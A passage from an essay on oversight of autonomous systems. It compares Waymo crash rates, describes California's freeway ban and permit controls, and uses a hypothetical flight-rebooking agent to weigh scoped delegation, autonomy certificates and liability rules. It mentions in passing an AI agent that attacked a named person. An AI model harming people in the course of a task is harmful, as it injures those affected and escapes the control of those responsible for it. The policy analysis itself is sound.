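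The figure is much more relevant to a ban on driverless cars on ordinary streets, which California did not impose. Under the caution rule, a single nervous pedestrian could demand such a ban. If average human drivers then drove 10 million miles in place of Waymo's cars, injury crashes would rise from about 7 to about 38 at the reported rates. The ban would probably make the streets more dangerous for pedestrians too, since Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians over a distance in which 93 would be expected at the benchmark rate.

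Less autonomy is therefore not always safer for outsiders. If an agent doesn't act, usually a person does, or the agent waits, and both have risks. In the rebooking example, the error rates happen to make A the safest setting for Ben. For city driving, the evidence suggests that more autonomy is safer for outsiders.

Whether the freeway ban makes outsiders safer also depends on what replaces the rides. A passenger might take a Waymo through city streets, hire a human driver who uses the freeway, or stay at home. Road crews are probably safer without cars that have repeatedly driven into their work zones. Other motorists could be less safe if tired or drunk people drive some of the trips instead, but there are no good figures on this. Given the repeated incidents and the lack of freeway data, a temporary ban with conditions for return seems reasonable, especially since it let Waymo continue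 on city streets. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week there, and the same incidents would not have justified stopping them.

Waymo's freeway service is another example of the range rule. When the service began, it was open only to customers who had selected a "freeway" preference in the app, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. The state decided where the cars could drive without a human driver, Waymo decided how much of that to offer, and the passenger chose within the offer. After the ban, Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in states that still allowed them, and a passenger in Phoenix could not overrule that decision. The road crews depended on the regulator. Passengers' preferences never protected them, just as Ana's choice of setting doesn't reliably protect Ben.

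### Legal limits in permits

California could act quickly because the DMV could add a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The state also divides its share of the decision between two regulators. The DMV approves the vehicles and the conditions in which they may drive, while the California Public Utilities Commission approves the plan for keeping passengers safe, as it did for Waymo's expanded service in August (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

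Under rules from 2026, local emergency officials can declare a temporary "do not enter" zone that driverless cars must leave or avoid, Sierra Daily News reports. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, the company must direct its fleet away within two minutes, and violations can lead to permit restrictions or suspension. A fire chief can therefore clear a street of driverless cars without asking Waymo or its passengers. Scott Shambaugh could not call anyone with similar power over the AI agent that attacked him.

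These limits are enforceable because a few identifiable companies hold permits they don't want to lose. Requiring a permit for every rebooking agent would cost far more than the risk justifies, and the mandatory rules of consumer law already address some of that risk. Legislators could instead require airlines' reservation systems to reject irreversible changes to a ticket unless the passenger, or someone the passenger had authorised, entered a confirmation code. This check would apply to every agent, including badly designed ones, but it would need an exception for nights like that of the storm.

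### Scoped and revocable delegation

Permits aren't detailed enough to record which days Ben can travel, so the parties could use scoped delegation for that. In scoped delegation, a person gives an agent permission to take particular actions, up to a stated amount and until a stated time. The permission is revocable if the person can withdraw it before the agent acts.

Suppose Ana lets the agent rebook her on any flight between the 19th and the 22nd for up to 300 euros, and Ben lets it move his flight to the 21st or later. If the agent finds two seats on the 21st for 280 euros each, both permissions cover the purchase, so it can book without asking anyone. If it finds seats only on the 19th, it has to ask Ben, because his permission doesn't cover that date. The company could add its own limits. Each party would control its own part of the decision, and the agent would interrupt people less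 than it does under A.

Parts of this already exist. Administrators can set binding limits on their staff's use of Codex, for example, and users can choose a mode within those limits. But those controls are for deployers and users. Ben would need a way to issue his own permission and prove that it came from him, and those products don't provide one.

Withdrawing a permission is also harder when several companies are involved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that a single organisation governs, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. At each step, the deployer can apply fewer of the controls itself. If Ben withdraws his permission, the travel company can stop its own agent, but it can't stop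 an airline's agent already acting on the request unless the two companies have agreed how to pass the withdrawal on. The report also identifies a gap in standards for agent identity. Without such standards, the airline may not know whose permission it is relying on.

### Autonomy certificates

An airline that wants to admit only cautious agents needs to know how much autonomy each agent has. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates that would provide this information. Each certificate is a digital document that states the highest of their five autonomy levels at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. Other companies and agents could read the certificate before dealing with the agent, so the airline could accept agents certified up to level 4, where the user is an approver, and refuse those certified for level 5.

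To get a certificate, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent acts at the stated level of autonomy and no higher. The body could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company. It would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. If the developer added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment, the developer would need to renew the certificate, though minor changes could go through a faster review.

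No such scheme is in operation, and several difficulties would remain if one were. Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by letting it attempt a set of tasks alone, then with a user who only grants or refuses approvals, and then with progressively more help until it succeeds often enough. The rebooking agent's level would depend on the success rate required. It gets 95% of trips right under C, so it belongs at level 5 if the pass mark is 95%. If the pass mark is 98%, it needs Ana's approvals and belongs at level 4, and at 99% it needs her to check every step. Ben would want 99% and the company 95%, so they would disagree about the pass mark just as they disagreed about the agent's autonomy.

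Approvals can also offer almost no protection. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent at level 4 may be about as risky as one at level 5 if a user can unlock a dangerous action with one simple approval. If the user has stopped reading the prompts, the two levels are almost identical. Because the levels describe only the user's role, an agent could also keep its level 4 certificate by asking Ana about Ben's flight. To be useful to Ben, a certificate would have to state who must approve which actions.

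### Responsibility that follows control

The last mechanism, a financial one, could shift responsibility for an agent's mistakes to the deployer as the user's control over the agent shrinks. Driverless taxis already work somewhat like this in California, where the passenger controls almost nothing about the driving and the company risks its permit. In partially automated cars, by contrast, the person at the wheel must stay alert and take over when necessary. IIHS warns that this is hard because monotony wears down attention and many drivers trust the system too much.

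No general rule of this kind exists for AI agents, but a simple version is easy to test. Suppose the company pays none of the travellers' losses under A, half under B and all of them under C, and Ana is responsible for the rest. An error costs the two travellers 140 euros. The company chooses B, because its expected cost there is 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 140 = 2.6 euros, compared with 3.1 under A and 0.5 + 0.05 × 140 = 7.5 under C.

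With a second companion, however, the company's cost under B rises to 3.6 euros, while its cost under A stays at 3.1. The company would then switch to A and make Ana approve every step, mainly to make her responsible for the errors. Like Rafaela Vasquez in the Uber test car, though in a milder form, she would have a duty to supervise and little chance of doing it well.

Responsibility should therefore depend on whether the user had a realistic chance to prevent the error. The number of approvals she gave is poor evidence of that. If Ana saw a clear question showing the wrong date and approved it, she should bear some of the loss. The company should bear the loss if the date was on the eighteenth of 20 confirmation screens. Ben had no control in either case, so he should be able to recover his 100 euros from the company, which can then argue with Ana about her share.
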